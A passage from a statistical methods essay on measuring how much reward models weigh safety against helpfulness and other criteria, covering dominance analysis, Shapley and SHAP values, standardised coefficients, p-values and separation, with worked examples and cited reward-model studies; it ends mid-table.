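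ArmoRM scores well on safety overall, with 92.2 out of 100 in the safety category of the original RewardBench. But as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise*, its published benchmark results use the combined output. They are good evidence about the final reward but little evidence about any single head.

To examine how distinct safety is inside ArmoRM, Nadaf estimated a direction in the model's internal state for each of four qualities: helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It ranged from 0.341 to 0.954 across the six pairs of qualities, so none of the four was close to independent of the others. Some overlap is natural, because a better response is often better in several ways.

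There is also some evidence that ArmoRM handles safety somewhat separately from other qualities. Nadaf listed the ten internal components that contributed most to the reward for each quality and compared the lists. The components common to two lists made up 43% to 67% of all those on either list in ArmoRM, compared with 82% to 100% in Skywork, a reward model with a single output. The overlap in ArmoRM is apparently still too large for an analyst to rely on the safety head's name, so its score needs the same tests as any other safety score.

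### Testing the score before using it

Running the labeller on responses that experts have confirmed as violations shows what it misses. The test set should cover every type of violation in the target population, because a labeller that catches only blatant cases will yield an estimate of the penalty for those cases alone. By the rule of three, a labeller that catches all 50 known violations in a test set could still miss 6% of violations in general.

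Measuring the false-positive rate requires a separate test on safe responses from the dataset being analysed, including safe answers about dangerous subjects. The false-positive rate has to be well below the violation rate. A labeller that flags none of 1,000 safe responses could still have a false-positive rate of 0.3%. If the violation rate were 0.1%, only a quarter of its flags would then be correct.

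A second judge can score the same responses to estimate reliability. If the two judges are equally precise and their errors are independent, the correlation between their scores equals the reliability. But judges built on similar language models may make the same mistakes, and the correlation will then overestimate reliability.

Overall agreement between labellers is a poor guide to how reliable rare labels are. Two independent labellers like the one in the worked example would agree on about 98% of responses, but both would flag only about 5% of the responses that at least one of them flagged. Counting a response as a violation only when both flag it would leave about 110 flags in 100,000 responses, 100 of them correct, and would bring the estimated effect back to about −4.5.

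Overlap with refusal and length is harder to judge from a correlation. Refusing is often the safe response to a harmful request, so removing everything that safety shares with refusal would remove part of safety. Comparing the scores of refusals and full answers separately for harmful and harmless requests is more useful. A good safety score should be much higher for refusals than for full answers when the request is harmful, and about the same when it is harmless. If refusals also score much higher on harmless requests, the score is partly measuring refusal. To test for length, the analyst can pad a safe answer with harmless detail, or add a warning to a harmful one, and see whether the safety score changes.

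## Ranking criteria with dominance analysis and Shapley values

Even an accurate safety score overlaps with other criteria, such as helpfulness, so an analyst could credit part of the spread in rewards to safety or to those criteria. Dominance analysis and Shapley values are popular ways to divide that shared part.

### Fitting every subset of the criteria

Budescu introduced dominance analysis in 1993, and Azen and Budescu extended it in 2003. The analyst fits a regression for every subset of the criteria and records each R-squared. The gain from a criterion is the R-squared with it minus the R-squared without it.

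Suppose the reward has a correlation of 0.6 with helpfulness and 0.4 with safety, and the two criteria have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. With one predictor, R-squared is the squared correlation, so helpfulness alone explains 0.36 of the variance and safety alone explains 0.16. Together they explain

R² = (0.6² + 0.4² − 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.373

Safety adds 0.160 to the proportion of variance explained if it enters first and 0.013 if it enters after helpfulness. Helpfulness adds 0.360 if it enters first and 0.213 if it enters after safety. An analyst would therefore credit safety with 43% of the explained variance if it entered first and 4% if it entered last. Averaging each criterion's two gains gives 0.287 for helpfulness and 0.087 for safety, which add up to 0.373.

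Azen and Budescu distinguish three kinds of dominance. One criterion completely dominates another if it adds more to every subset that contains neither of them. It conditionally dominates the other if, for every subset size, its average gain over all subsets of that size is larger. It generally dominates the other if the mean of those averages is larger. Complete dominance implies conditional dominance, which implies general dominance.

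The three definitions of dominance always agree when there are two criteria, but they can disagree when there are three. Suppose we add thoroughness, which has a correlation of 0.6 with the reward, 0.9 with helpfulness and 0.3 with safety.

| Criteria already in the regression | Gain from helpfulness | Gain from safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.360 | 0.160 |
| Safety (for helpfulness) or helpfulness (for safety) | 0.213 | 0.013 |
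| Thoroughness | 0.019 | 0.053 |
| Both of the others | 0.0001 | 0.034 |
| Average used for general dominance | 0.159 | 0.076 |

Helpfulness adds more to an empty regression, but safety adds more once thoroughness is included, so neither completely dominates the other. Conditional dominance fails too, because safety adds more when the other two criteria are already included. Helpfulness ranks above safety only by general dominance. A published ranking usually contains only the last row, so it doesn't show that helpfulness adds almost nothing to the other two criteria.

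The number of regressions doubles with each added criterion. Ten criteria require 1,024, and the 87 attributes in *JudgeProfile* would require about 10²⁶. For long lists, analysts have to average over a random sample of the orders in which criteria can be added to the regression.

### One average under three names

The average used for general dominance is also called LMG, after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who proposed it in 1980. They added the predictors one at a time in every possible order and averaged each predictor's gain over all the orders. Grömping's *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* describes how researchers in several fields later reinvented this method, and notes that dominance analysis assigns exactly the same shares.

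The two averages match because of how random orders work. In a random order of p criteria, safety is equally likely to have 0, 1, 2 or any other number up to p − 1 of the others ahead of it. Given that number, every subset of that size is equally likely to be the one ahead. Averaging over orders therefore amounts to averaging within each subset size and then across sizes:

share of criterion j = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ R²(S and j) − R²(S) ]

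The sum runs over every subset S that does not contain j, and |S| is the number of criteria in S.

This is also the formula for the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's earnings among its members. Here the members are criteria and the earnings are R-squared. In 1953, Shapley proved that only this division meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total. Two members who would add the same amount to every possible team receive equal shares. A member who never adds anything receives nothing. If the same members play two games, each member's share in the combined game is the sum of their shares in the two games.

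So an analyst who reports that dominance analysis and Shapley values give the same ranking has not found independent confirmation of it.

### What averaging solves and what it leaves alone

Averaging removes the arbitrary choice of which criterion to enter first. It also has a side effect, which Grömping's formula for two predictors makes visible. If b is a standardised coefficient and ρ is the correlation between the criteria, safety's share is

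b(safety)² + b(safety) × b(helpfulness) × ρ + ½ [ b(helpfulness)² − b(safety)² ] × ρ²

In the two-criterion example, the standardised coefficients are 0.133 for safety and 0.533 for helpfulness, so the three terms in safety's share are 0.018, 0.036 and 0.033. The first depends only on safety's own coefficient. The second is half of the part that the two criteria explain jointly, and the third moves credit from helpfulness, the stronger criterion, to safety. The last two terms both come from the overlap between the criteria, and they make up almost four fifths of safety's share.

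A criterion that has no effect on the reward can still receive a share. If the reward depended only on helpfulness, with the same correlation of 0.6, safety would still have a correlation of 0.3 with the reward through helpfulness. Its Shapley share would be 0.045 out of an R-squared of 0.36. Shapley's condition that a member who never adds anything receives nothing doesn't apply here, because safety raises R-squared when helpfulness is left out of the regression.

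Grömping defends this behaviour for cases in which one predictor may act through another. If making an answer safer also made it clearer, and the reward model responded only to clarity, safety would have a coefficient of zero but still affect the reward through clarity. The regression cannot show which criterion influences which. She also describes an alternative, PMVD, which uses the data to weight some orders more than others and gives no share to a criterion with a zero coefficient. In the two-criterion example, it assigns 0.351 to helpfulness and 0.022 to safety. But in her simulations, PMVD's estimates varied more from sample to sample than LMG's when the predictors were positively correlated.

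Neither method adjusts for how much a criterion varies. Every regression in a dominance analysis uses the same responses, so violations that are rare in one regression are rare in all of them. When the criteria are independent, a criterion adds the same explained variance to every subset, so averaging over subsets doesn't change its share. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) shows that Shapley values equal the ordinary variance shares in that case, so safety still receives 1.2% in the worked function at a violation rate of 0.1%.

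Owen and Prieur also analyse two yes-or-no inputs that never occur together. In their example, the inputs are whether a sea turtle is male and whether it is carrying eggs, and the output is its weight. If the two inputs have equal effects and neither is present in most cases, the more common one has the larger Shapley value. The same can happen with two kinds of violation. Suppose a reward model deducts 5 points for instructions for violence, which occur in 1% of responses, and 5 points for encouraging self-harm, which occurs in 0.1%. If no response contains both, Shapley values assign about 91% of the variance explained by the two violations to instructions for violence and 9% to encouraging self-harm.

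People often divide R-squared among predictors to decide which one to change. Grömping warns that an intervention may also change the correlations among the predictors, with unexpected effects on the variance. Training a chatbot against a reward model is such an intervention because it can change how often violations occur and how strongly they correlate with helpfulness. Shares computed from the old responses may therefore describe the new ones poorly.

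### Do Shapley values handle correlation well?

In *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021) make two objections to Shapley values in regression. One is that the average includes regressions nobody believes in. In the two-criterion example, half of the orders add safety before helpfulness, so safety's contribution is calculated from a regression that omits helpfulness and describes this reward model badly.

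Their other objection is that a predictor loses importance when the analyst adds similar ones. If an outcome depends on one predictor with coefficient β and variance 1, and the list of predictors contains d perfectly correlated copies of it, each copy has a Shapley value of β²/d. Similarly, adding thoroughness in the example above reduced helpfulness's share from 0.287 to 0.159, although the correlation between helpfulness and the reward stayed at 0.6.

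Analysts often divide safety into several overlapping scores, such as toxicity, illegality and physical harm, which can make each score look unimportant. If the two-criterion analysis had five identical safety scores instead of one, their combined share would rise from 0.087 to 0.136, but each would receive only 0.027. Someone who dropped all five because each looked negligible would remove safety altogether. Grouping near-duplicates before the analysis avoids this.

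Verdinelli and Wasserman propose measuring how important a predictor would be if it were independent of the others. In a linear model without interactions, this is the squared coefficient times the predictor's variance. This value doesn't depend on the correlation between predictors, but it is harder to estimate when they are strongly correlated, because the data then contain few of the necessary combinations of predictor values. No method in their simulations did well in every case, and Verdinelli and Wasserman describe the wider debate as far from settled.

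Owen and Prieur argue for Shapley values by pointing to problems with an older approach, which extends the analysis of variance to correlated inputs. That approach can give an input negative importance, so that an input with no effect ranks above one that matters. It also requires every combination of inputs to be possible, which is a demanding condition for language-model responses because a flat refusal never contains detailed instructions. Shapley values of explained variance are always defined and never negative, and changing a criterion's units does not affect them. If two inputs determine each other exactly, they receive equal shares, which Owen and Prieur consider reasonable because the outcome is equally a function of either.

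The table shows how the methods divide the same reward variance in the two-criterion example.

| Method | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Gain when entered first | 0.360 | 0.160 |
| Gain when entered last | 0.213 | 0.013 |
| General dominance, LMG or Shapley value | 0.287 | 0.087 |
| PMVD | 0.351 | 0.022 |
| Decorrelated importance | 0.284 | 0.018 |

Shapley values seem a reasonable way to summarise which criteria predict the spread in a dataset. Verdinelli and Wasserman's objection is strong when the question is whether a reward model responds to safety, because the analyst then wants to know what happens when safety changes and helpfulness does not. But their alternative still multiplies by the criterion's variance, so it is smaller when violations are rare, just as a variance share is.

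### Measuring fit when the outcome is a choice

R-squared works for numerical rewards, but there are several competing substitutes for logistic regressions on choices between two responses. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, argue that a suitable measure should never fall when a predictor is added, and should be 0 for a model without predictors and 1 for a perfect model. If the measure also has a clear meaning, the Shapley values inherit it.

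The log-likelihood, which some software uses, never falls when a predictor is added, but it lacks fixed endpoints such as 0 and 1. Its Shapley values can therefore rank predictors but give little indication of how much each one explains. In an insurance example, the five largest values ranged from 1.0 to 2.9, which could easily look substantial, but all 13 predictors together explained only 3.4% on a measure that runs from 0 to 1.

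For that scale, Acemoglu and colleagues recommend the Kullback-Leibler R-squared. For yes-or-no outcomes it is the same as McFadden's measure:

1 − (log-likelihood with the criteria) / (log-likelihood without them)

They assume that every model includes a constant term. Regressions on pairs usually omit it because the order of the responses is arbitrary. The model without criteria then gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, so its log-likelihood is the number of pairs times ln(0.5), and the measure still runs from 0 to 1.

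A rarely violated safety criterion scores even lower on McFadden's R-squared than on ordinary R-squared. If a yes-or-no safety variable enters the model first, it can improve on a 50% prediction only for pairs in which exactly one response is a violation, so McFadden's R-squared cannot exceed the share of such pairs in the data. At a violation rate of 0.1%, that limit is about 0.2% if the responses are independent, however large the penalty. With numerical rewards, by contrast, a larger penalty increases the variance that safety explains.

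An analyst who has the reward model can account for the size of each win by regressing the difference between the two responses' scores instead of which response won. A regression on the winner alone treats a 5-point gap and a 0.1-point gap the same.

### How certain is a rank?

Shares are estimates, so two criteria with similar shares could swap ranks in another sample. In the worked function, safety's true share is slightly larger than helpfulness's when 5% of responses are violations, but helpfulness would rank first in about one in six samples of 1,000 responses. Most of this uncertainty comes from variation in the number of violations, which would typically be between 43 and 57.

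Analysts usually estimate such uncertainty with the bootstrap. They draw many samples from the data with replacement, each the same size as the original, and repeat the whole analysis on each one. The results show how often each criterion takes each rank. Grömping found that simple bootstrap intervals for LMG shares were sometimes too narrow and missed the true value up to about twice as often as they should.

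The bootstrap is especially hard to use when violations are rare. If a dataset contains three violations, about 5% of the bootstrap samples will contain none, and the regression cannot estimate an effect in those samples. If all the violations answer the same prompt, resampling individual responses will also make the estimate look too certain. It is safer to resample whole prompts, or whole chatbots if responses cluster by chatbot.

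*Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2020) derives intervals that need no resampling, along with a test of whether two shares differ. Its main result assumes that the data roughly follow a multivariate normal distribution or belong to a somewhat broader family. A label that equals 1 in one response out of a thousand is far from normally distributed, so I would test these intervals on simulated data before relying on them for a rare yes-or-no criterion.

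An analyst can be almost certain of safety's rank and still be misled, because the rank doesn't show how large the penalty for a violation is. At a violation rate of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 responses would usually contain between 4 and 17 violations, and safety's share would usually be between about 0.5% and 2%. Helpfulness explains nearly half of the variance, so safety would rank below it in practically every sample.

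### SHAP values for individual responses

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017. It uses Shapley values to divide a single prediction instead of R-squared. The SHAP values for a response add up to the difference between its predicted reward and the average prediction. In a linear regression with independent criteria, each value is simply

SHAP value = coefficient × (criterion's score − criterion's average score)

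At a violation rate of 0.1%, the average of V in the worked function is 0.001. The SHAP value for safety is therefore −5 × 0.999, or about −5, for a violating response and +0.005 for a safe one.

To turn these values into a ranking, analysts usually average their absolute sizes over the dataset. For safety the result is

0.001 × 4.995 + 0.999 × 0.005 ≈ 0.01

Assuming helpfulness is normally distributed, its mean absolute SHAP value is about 0.80. By this measure, helpfulness looks 80 times as important as safety, even though safety has by far the largest SHAP value on almost every response that contains a violation.

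Helpfulness leads by a factor of only 40 in variance share, because squaring gives more weight to rare, large effects. Safety overtakes helpfulness at a violation rate of about 4.2% by variance share, but only at about 8.7% by mean absolute SHAP value, so the two summaries rank the criteria differently between those rates.

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* deals with this problem by reporting ranks next to the averages. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova trained 25 copies of a reward model on different subsets of each of two preference datasets, one of which was PRISM. Each pair of responses was in the training data of 20 copies. They then trained a small neural network to predict from a pair's features how well the reward models reproduced the human choice. The SHAP values explain that prediction, so they concern the reward models' accuracy, not the rewards.

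For each pair, the researchers ranked the features by absolute SHAP value. They averaged each feature's ranks only over pairs in which it was active. A feature of the responses was active when the two responses differed on it. The figures below are for PRISM, and a rank of 1 is the highest.

| Feature | Pairs in which it is active | Mean absolute value, training pairs | Rank when active, training pairs | Mean absolute value, held-out pairs | Rank when active, held-out pairs |
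|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the human scores | 100% | 0.35 | 1.5 | 0.11 | 5.8 |
| Number of distinct words | 97.8% | 0.07 | 7.2 | 0.16 | 3.2 |
| Participant's safety rating for the conversation | 94.3% | 0.01 | 54.5 | 0.02 | 51.4 |
| Flag from an automatic moderation tool | 0.57% | 0.00 | 2.8 | 0.00 | 4.1 |

The moderation flag is the least important of these four features by mean absolute value. But when it is active, it ranks far above the safety rating and, on training pairs, also above the number of distinct words. The researchers call the mean absolute value "inappropriate for evaluating features that are rarely active".

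Their ranks also have a weakness because they are harmonic means, which depend mostly on the best ranks. A feature that came 1st in one pair and 100th in another would have a harmonic mean rank of about 2, so the moderation flag could be decisive in some pairs and irrelevant in many others. A simpler addition to any SHAP summary is the average value among violating responses, with the number of such responses. For the worked function at a violation rate of 0.1%, the average would be −5.0, from about ten responses in 10,000.

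### Standardised coefficients

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* gives a good reason for using standardised coefficients. The researchers trained 11 language models in three simulated environments, in which a judge model predicted how satisfied a user would be. For 15,636 responses to users who wanted encouragement or agreement, they regressed the reward on a harm score and features of the text.

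Standardising made the coefficients comparable across the three environments, where the rewards had very different spreads. The last column below, calculated from the other figures, gives the effect of harm in points of reward when harm is the only predictor.

| Environment | Standard deviation of reward | R-squared, harm only | R-squared, harm and text features | Reward points per standard deviation of harm |
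|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action Advice | 0.84 | 0.291 | 0.477 | 0.45 |
| Therapy Talk | 0.91 | 0.054 | 0.241 | 0.21 |
| Political QA | 2.73 | 0.652 | 0.698 | 2.20 |

Harm seems to matter about half as much in Therapy Talk as in Action Advice, perhaps because a standard deviation of harm is a smaller amount of harm in Therapy Talk. If harm scores there varied slightly less than half as much as in Action Advice, one point of harm would change the reward equally in both. The researchers warn that the low figure for Therapy Talk does not show that its judge rewarded harm less, since the models may have produced safer answers there. In a sample that people also rated, the average harm score was 1.7 out of 5 in Therapy Talk and 2.5 in Action Advice.

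Standardising the reward divides every coefficient by the same number, so the ranking within an environment stays the same, as the researchers note. Standardising the criteria can reverse the ranking because it multiplies each coefficient by that criterion's standard deviation. In the worked function at a violation rate of 0.1%, the raw coefficients are −5 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, while the fully standardised ones are −0.11 and 0.70.

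To compare reward models with different scales, an analyst can standardise the reward and leave the violation variable as 0 or 1. The result still depends somewhat on prevalence, because violations add to the spread of the reward. Dividing the reward by its standard deviation among safe responses removes this dependence. In the worked function that standard deviation is 1.41, so a violation lowers the reward by 3.5 standard deviations at every violation rate.

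### Importance without direction

Shapley shares, like other variance shares, lose the sign of an effect, and so do mean absolute SHAP values. Neither would reveal a preference for unsafe answers like the one on LMArena. Standardised coefficients keep the sign, unless the analyst ranks them by absolute size.

A Shapley share can suggest the wrong direction even when safety and the reward are positively correlated. If the correlation between safety and the reward in the two-criterion example is 0.2 instead of 0.4, and nothing else changes, R-squared is still 0.373 and safety still adds 0.013 after helpfulness, but safety's standardised coefficient is −0.133 instead of +0.133. Safer answers score higher on average only because they tend to be more helpful, and among equally helpful answers the less safe ones score higher. Safety's Shapley share is 0.027, which could be mistaken for mild approval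 of safety. Printing the signed coefficient beside each share would show that the effect is negative.

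## Reading p-values without treating them as importance

Regression software usually prints a p-value beside each coefficient. A low p-value means that the observed coefficient would be surprising if the criterion had no effect. The p-value depends on much more than the size of the effect, so ranking criteria by it can misstate their importance.

### What goes into a test statistic

Software calculates the p-value from a test statistic, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error. In a linear regression with uncorrelated criteria, it is about

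test statistic = effect × √(number of responses) × (standard deviation of the criterion) / (standard deviation of the noise)

A value beyond about 2 in either direction gives a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for calling a result statistically significant.

Suppose the worked function also gives a little credit for formatting:

reward = H − 5V + 0.05F + noise

The formatting score F has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent of everything else. Exactly one of the analyst's 10,000 responses contains a violation, so the standard deviation of V is √(0.0001 × 0.9999), or about 0.01.

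| Criterion | Effect | Standard deviation | Standard error | Typical test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 0.05 | 1 | 0.01 | 5 |
| Violation | −5 | 0.01 | 1 | −5 |

A safety violation has a hundred times the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in formatting, yet both have a p-value of about 0.0000006 because their test statistics are −5 and 5. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a safe response beats an otherwise identical unsafe one 99.3% of the time, while a response with formatting one standard deviation better wins 51.2% of the time. Adding 30,000 safe responses would double the test statistic for formatting to 10 but leave the one for the violation near −5.

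Ranking by p-value is closely related to a method from the previous section. Coleman notes that it is equivalent to ranking criteria by the R-squared each adds when it enters last:

(test statistic)² = (gain when entered last) / (1 − R²) × (number of responses − number of coefficients)

In the earlier example with two correlated criteria, safety adds 0.013 after helpfulness. With 100 responses, that gain has a test statistic of 1.4 and a p-value of 0.15, but with 1,000 responses the statistic is 4.6 and the p-value is below 0.00001. P-values therefore depend on how much data the analyst collected, and ranking criteria by p-value has the same weakness as using variance shares when violations are rare.

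A tiny p-value from a single violation is also somewhat suspect. *A Machine Learning Alternative to P-values* (Lu and Ishwaran, 2017) stresses that the calculation assumes both that the coefficient is zero and that the whole regression model is correct. With one violation, the analyst cannot check whether violating responses are as noisy as safe ones, or whether something else about that response lowered its reward. Common "robust" standard errors, which allow the noise to differ between responses, are even less reliable here. The regression fits a lone violation exactly, so these formulas treat it as noiseless, and the test statistic comes out near −500.

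### Researchers who rank by significance

Researchers have long confused statistical significance with importance. *Concepts of Relative Importance in Recent Scientific Literature* (Kruskal and Majors, 1989) sampled papers that discussed relative importance and criticised the use of significance to measure it. *Sparsity Oriented Importance Learning for High-dimensional Linear Regression* (Ye, Yang and Yang, 2016) still listed test statistics and p-values among proposed importance measures. Software can encourage this confusion. According to Coleman, the R package caret uses the test statistic to select predictors in linear models.

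In 2016 the American Statistical Association took the unusual step of issuing a formal statement on p-values. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) lists six principles, the fifth of which is that a p-value does not measure the size of an effect or the importance of a result. Wasserstein and Lazar acknowledge that nothing in the statement was new and that statisticians had been giving the same warnings for decades, "to little avail".

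Lu and Ishwaran give a medical example of how far a variable's p-value can diverge from its importance for prediction. Using data on 2,231 patients with heart failure, they measured how much worse a model ranked patients by risk when it lost the information in one variable. A previous heart attack had a p-value of 0.012, but losing that information did not make the ranking worse. Blood sodium improved the ranking slightly, even though its p-value of 0.071 missed the usual threshold. Their measure does not solve the problem of rare violations, however, because it also averages over all cases.

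### When "not significant" means "not enough violations"

The opposite error is to read "not significant" as "no effect". Whether that reading is reasonable depends on the test's power, its probability of detecting an effect of a given size. The table shows the power of a test at the 0.05 threshold when the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and there are many safe responses.

| Violations in the data | Penalty of 0.5 points | Penalty of 1 point | Penalty of 2 points |
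|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 17% | 52% |
| 5 | 20% | 61% | 99% |
| 10 | 35% | 89% | Nearly 100% |
| 50 | 94% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The 5-point penalty in the worked function is so large that even one violation gives a power of 99.9%. Real penalties may be much smaller. As a rough rule, a power of 80% requires

number of violations = 8 × (standard deviation of the noise / penalty)²

A penalty of half a point therefore requires about 32 violations.

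Testing many criteria at once makes a false positive more likely. If an analyst tests 15 criteria that have no effect and the tests are independent, there is a 54% chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. But with ten violations and a penalty of 1 point, correcting for 15 tests also reduces the power from 89% to 59%. An analyst who reads "not significant" as "unimportant" will therefore dismiss a real safety penalty more often after applying the correction.

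### When the safe response always wins

Suppose a dataset has only five pairs in which exactly one response is a violation, and the reward model prefers the safe response in all five. If it were indifferent to safety, each pair would be a coin toss. The probability of a result this one-sided in either direction would be

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

An analyst could therefore report no significant effect of safety for a reward model that chose the safe response in all five pairs. With only five pairs, no result could have reached the 0.05 threshold in this test, however large the penalty. Six wins out of six would give p = 0.031, and after a Bonferroni correction for 15 tests, significance would require ten out of ten. The exact 95% confidence interval for the win rate after five wins out of five runs from 48% to 100%.

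Logistic regression can make the same result look far weaker. If b is the safety coefficient, the log-likelihood of the five wins is

5 × ln(1 / (1 + exp(−b)))

The likelihood keeps rising as b grows, so no finite value of b fits best. Statisticians call this separation. Heinze and Schemper (2002) describe in *A solution to the problem of separation in logistic regression* how the likelihood converges during fitting while at least one estimate tends to infinity.

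In practice, the software stops at some large estimate and reports it. The usual Wald test then divides this estimate by its standard error, which grows much faster than the estimate. If the software stops at b = 10, the standard error is 66 and the p-value is 0.88. If it stops at b = 20, the standard error is about 9,850 and the p-value is 0.998.

The Wald test can also mislead when separation is only approximate, as the table shows for 50 pairs. The likelihood-ratio test compares how well the regression fits with and without the safety criterion, and the square root of its statistic is on roughly the same scale as the Wald statistic.

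| Pairs won by the safe response | Coefficient | Wald statistic | Square root of likelihood-ratio statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| 46 of 50 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| 49 of 50 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| 50 of 50 | Infinite | Near 0 | 8.3 |

By the Wald test, 49 wins provide no more evidence than 40, and 50 wins provide almost none. *On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests* (2020) confirms that the likelihood-ratio test cannot show this pattern, known as the Hauck-Donner effect.

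Some analysts respond to an infinite estimate by dropping the predictor that caused it. *Bias Reduction as a Remedy to the Consequences of Infinite Estimates* (2021) describes this as the basis of most methods in econometrics and warns that it can cause problems. Dropping a safety criterion this way would be perverse, because the analyst would be removing it for predicting the reward model's choices perfectly.

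A better remedy is Firth's method, which adds a term to the log-likelihood:

log-likelihood + ½ ln |I(b)|

I(b) is the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the data determine the coefficients. It shrinks towards zero as b becomes very large, so the added term penalises extreme values and keeps the estimate finite. With safety as the only predictor, the method amounts to adding half a win and half a loss. Five wins out of five become 5.5 wins and 0.5 losses, which gives a coefficient of ln(11), or 2.4. Fifty out of fifty give ln(101), or 4.6. When there are no losses, the estimate depends only on the number of pairs, so it is weak evidence of how large the safety penalty really is.

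The remedies can give different results in very small samples. For the five wins, the likelihood-ratio test gives a p-value of 0.008, the equivalent test with Firth's penalty gives 0.027, and the exact test gives 0.0625. The exact test is the safest here because it does not rely on a large-sample approximation. Exact methods also exist for regressions with several criteria, but they can require a lot of computing. Allison, in *Logistic regression for rare events*, points out that Firth's method takes almost no extra time and suggests there may be a case for always using it.

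Analysing the reward gap instead of which response wins also avoids separation. In the worked function, the gap between the safe and unsafe responses averages 5 points, with a standard deviation of 2. A t-test on five typical gaps would give a p-value of about 0.005.

### Rare outcomes and rare violations

Advice on rare events in logistic regression often cites *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001). Its main example has 303,814 observations of country pairs, of which 1,042, or 0.34%, were at war. King and Zeng show that ordinary logistic regression underestimates the probability of such events, even with thousands of observations, and they provide corrections.

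War is the outcome in King and Zeng's regression. In an attribution analysis, a violation is a predictor, and the outcome is which response won, which need not be rare. Their corrections for rare outcomes therefore don't generally solve the problem of rare violations. They become relevant if the analyst wants to predict a rare failure, such as the reward model scoring a violation above a safe response. In the worked function, this happens in about 0.6% of pairs with one violation. With 1,000 such pairs, King and Zeng's approximation for a simple case suggests that the estimated odds of failure would be about 8% too low.

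Their advice on collecting data is more widely useful. They recommend keeping all the rare events and a random sample of the rest, and say that collecting more than about two to five times as many non-events as events is seldom worthwhile. Selecting cases by their outcome requires a statistical correction, but selecting them by a predictor does not. An analyst can therefore keep every violation and only some of the safe responses without biasing the estimated penalty, provided the regression model is correct.

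Suppose the worked function scores 100,000 responses, including 100 violations. Keeping all the violations but only 500 safe responses raises the standard error of the penalty from 0.10 to just 0.11. This could save a lot of money if people have to rate every response for helpfulness. But the variance shares would change a lot, because violations would make up a sixth of the data instead of a thousandth.

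### Effect and evidence in SEAL

An earlier study of reward models, *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024), shows how differently the two kinds of figure can rank the same criteria. *SEAL* used GPT-4 Turbo to label every response in the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF on 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence. It then regressed the scores of an open-source reward model from OpenAssistant on these labels, with a separate constant for each prompt, and marked which effects remained significant after a Bonferroni correction.

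Their published table of coefficients covers 15 features, all of which are significant for the reward model trained on HH-RLHF. Every p-value appears as 0.000, so the features cannot be ranked by p-value. The table below shows six of the features. The last column is the test statistic, calculated from the two columns before it.

| Feature | Share of responses | Effect in reward points | Standard error | Effect divided by standard error |
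|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 92% | 2.09 | 0.014 | 149 |
| Breaks privacy | 0.9% | −1.10 | 0.030 | −37 |
| Helpful | 74% | 1.08 | 0.009 | 116 |
| Eloquent | 30% | 0.81 | 0.007 | 120 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.5% | −0.62 | 0.040 | −16 |
| Refusal | 4.8% | 0.61 | 0.015 | 41 |

The effect column lists estimates of how much the reward changes with each feature when the other labels stay the same. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the 2.09-point effect for harmlessness means a harmless response would beat an otherwise identical harmful one about 89% of the time. The standard errors and test statistics reflect how precise these estimates are.

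Breaking privacy has the second-largest effect of the 15 features but only the seventh-largest test statistic. Eloquence has a smaller effect but a test statistic more than three times as large, mainly because eloquent responses are common and privacy breaches are rare. The privacy figure may also understate the full penalty, because it comes from comparing responses with the same harmlessness label, and a response that breaks privacy will often lose the 2.09 points for harmlessness as well.

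Harmlessness ranks first on both measures. The 8% of responses that GPT-4 Turbo did not label harmless amount to about 26,000, so this dataset contained many violations overall.

The p-values also don't show that the effect of harmlessness changed direction between versions of the reward model. Revel and colleagues ran the same regression on an earlier version, which had not been trained on HH-RLHF. Harmlessness had an effect of −0.85 in that version, again with a p-value of 0.000.

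A confidence interval shows how large an effect might be, even when the result is not significant. In the earlier reward model, an insult raised the reward by 0.11 points, with a standard error of 0.046. The p-value was about 0.014 before the Bonferroni correction and 0.244 after it. The uncorrected 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.20 points. Rewards ranged from −6.9 to 7.1, so the effect is probably small even if it is not zero.

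The other result comes from a regression on the angle between the two versions' rewards for a pair, which measures how much training on HH-RLHF changed those rewards. When the preferred response broke privacy, the estimated effect on the angle was −5.4, with an uncorrected interval from −9.7 to −1.1 and a corrected p-value of 0.43. When it had a more positive tone, the estimated effect was only 2.2, but the corrected p-value was below 0.001. The higher p-value for privacy doesn't show that privacy mattered less than tone.

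These standard errors don't account for mistakes in the labels. When Revel and colleagues had two other language models label 1% of the data, the models largely agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on harmlessness, but some of their labels for eloquence and tone were uncorrelated with GPT-4 Turbo's. The standard error of 0.007 for eloquence therefore understates the uncertainty about its effect.

### What to report instead

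A results table should give the signed effect of a violation in reward points, its 95% confidence interval, and the number of violations (or of pairs with exactly one violation) behind the estimate. In a logistic regression with separation or near-separation, the interval should be based on the likelihood or Firth's penalised likelihood, because the usual interval has the same defect as the Wald test.

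The analyst can still report the p-value, along with the number of criteria tested. The examples below assume noise with a standard deviation of 1 and many safe responses.

| Estimated effect of a violation | 95% interval | Violations | p-value | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
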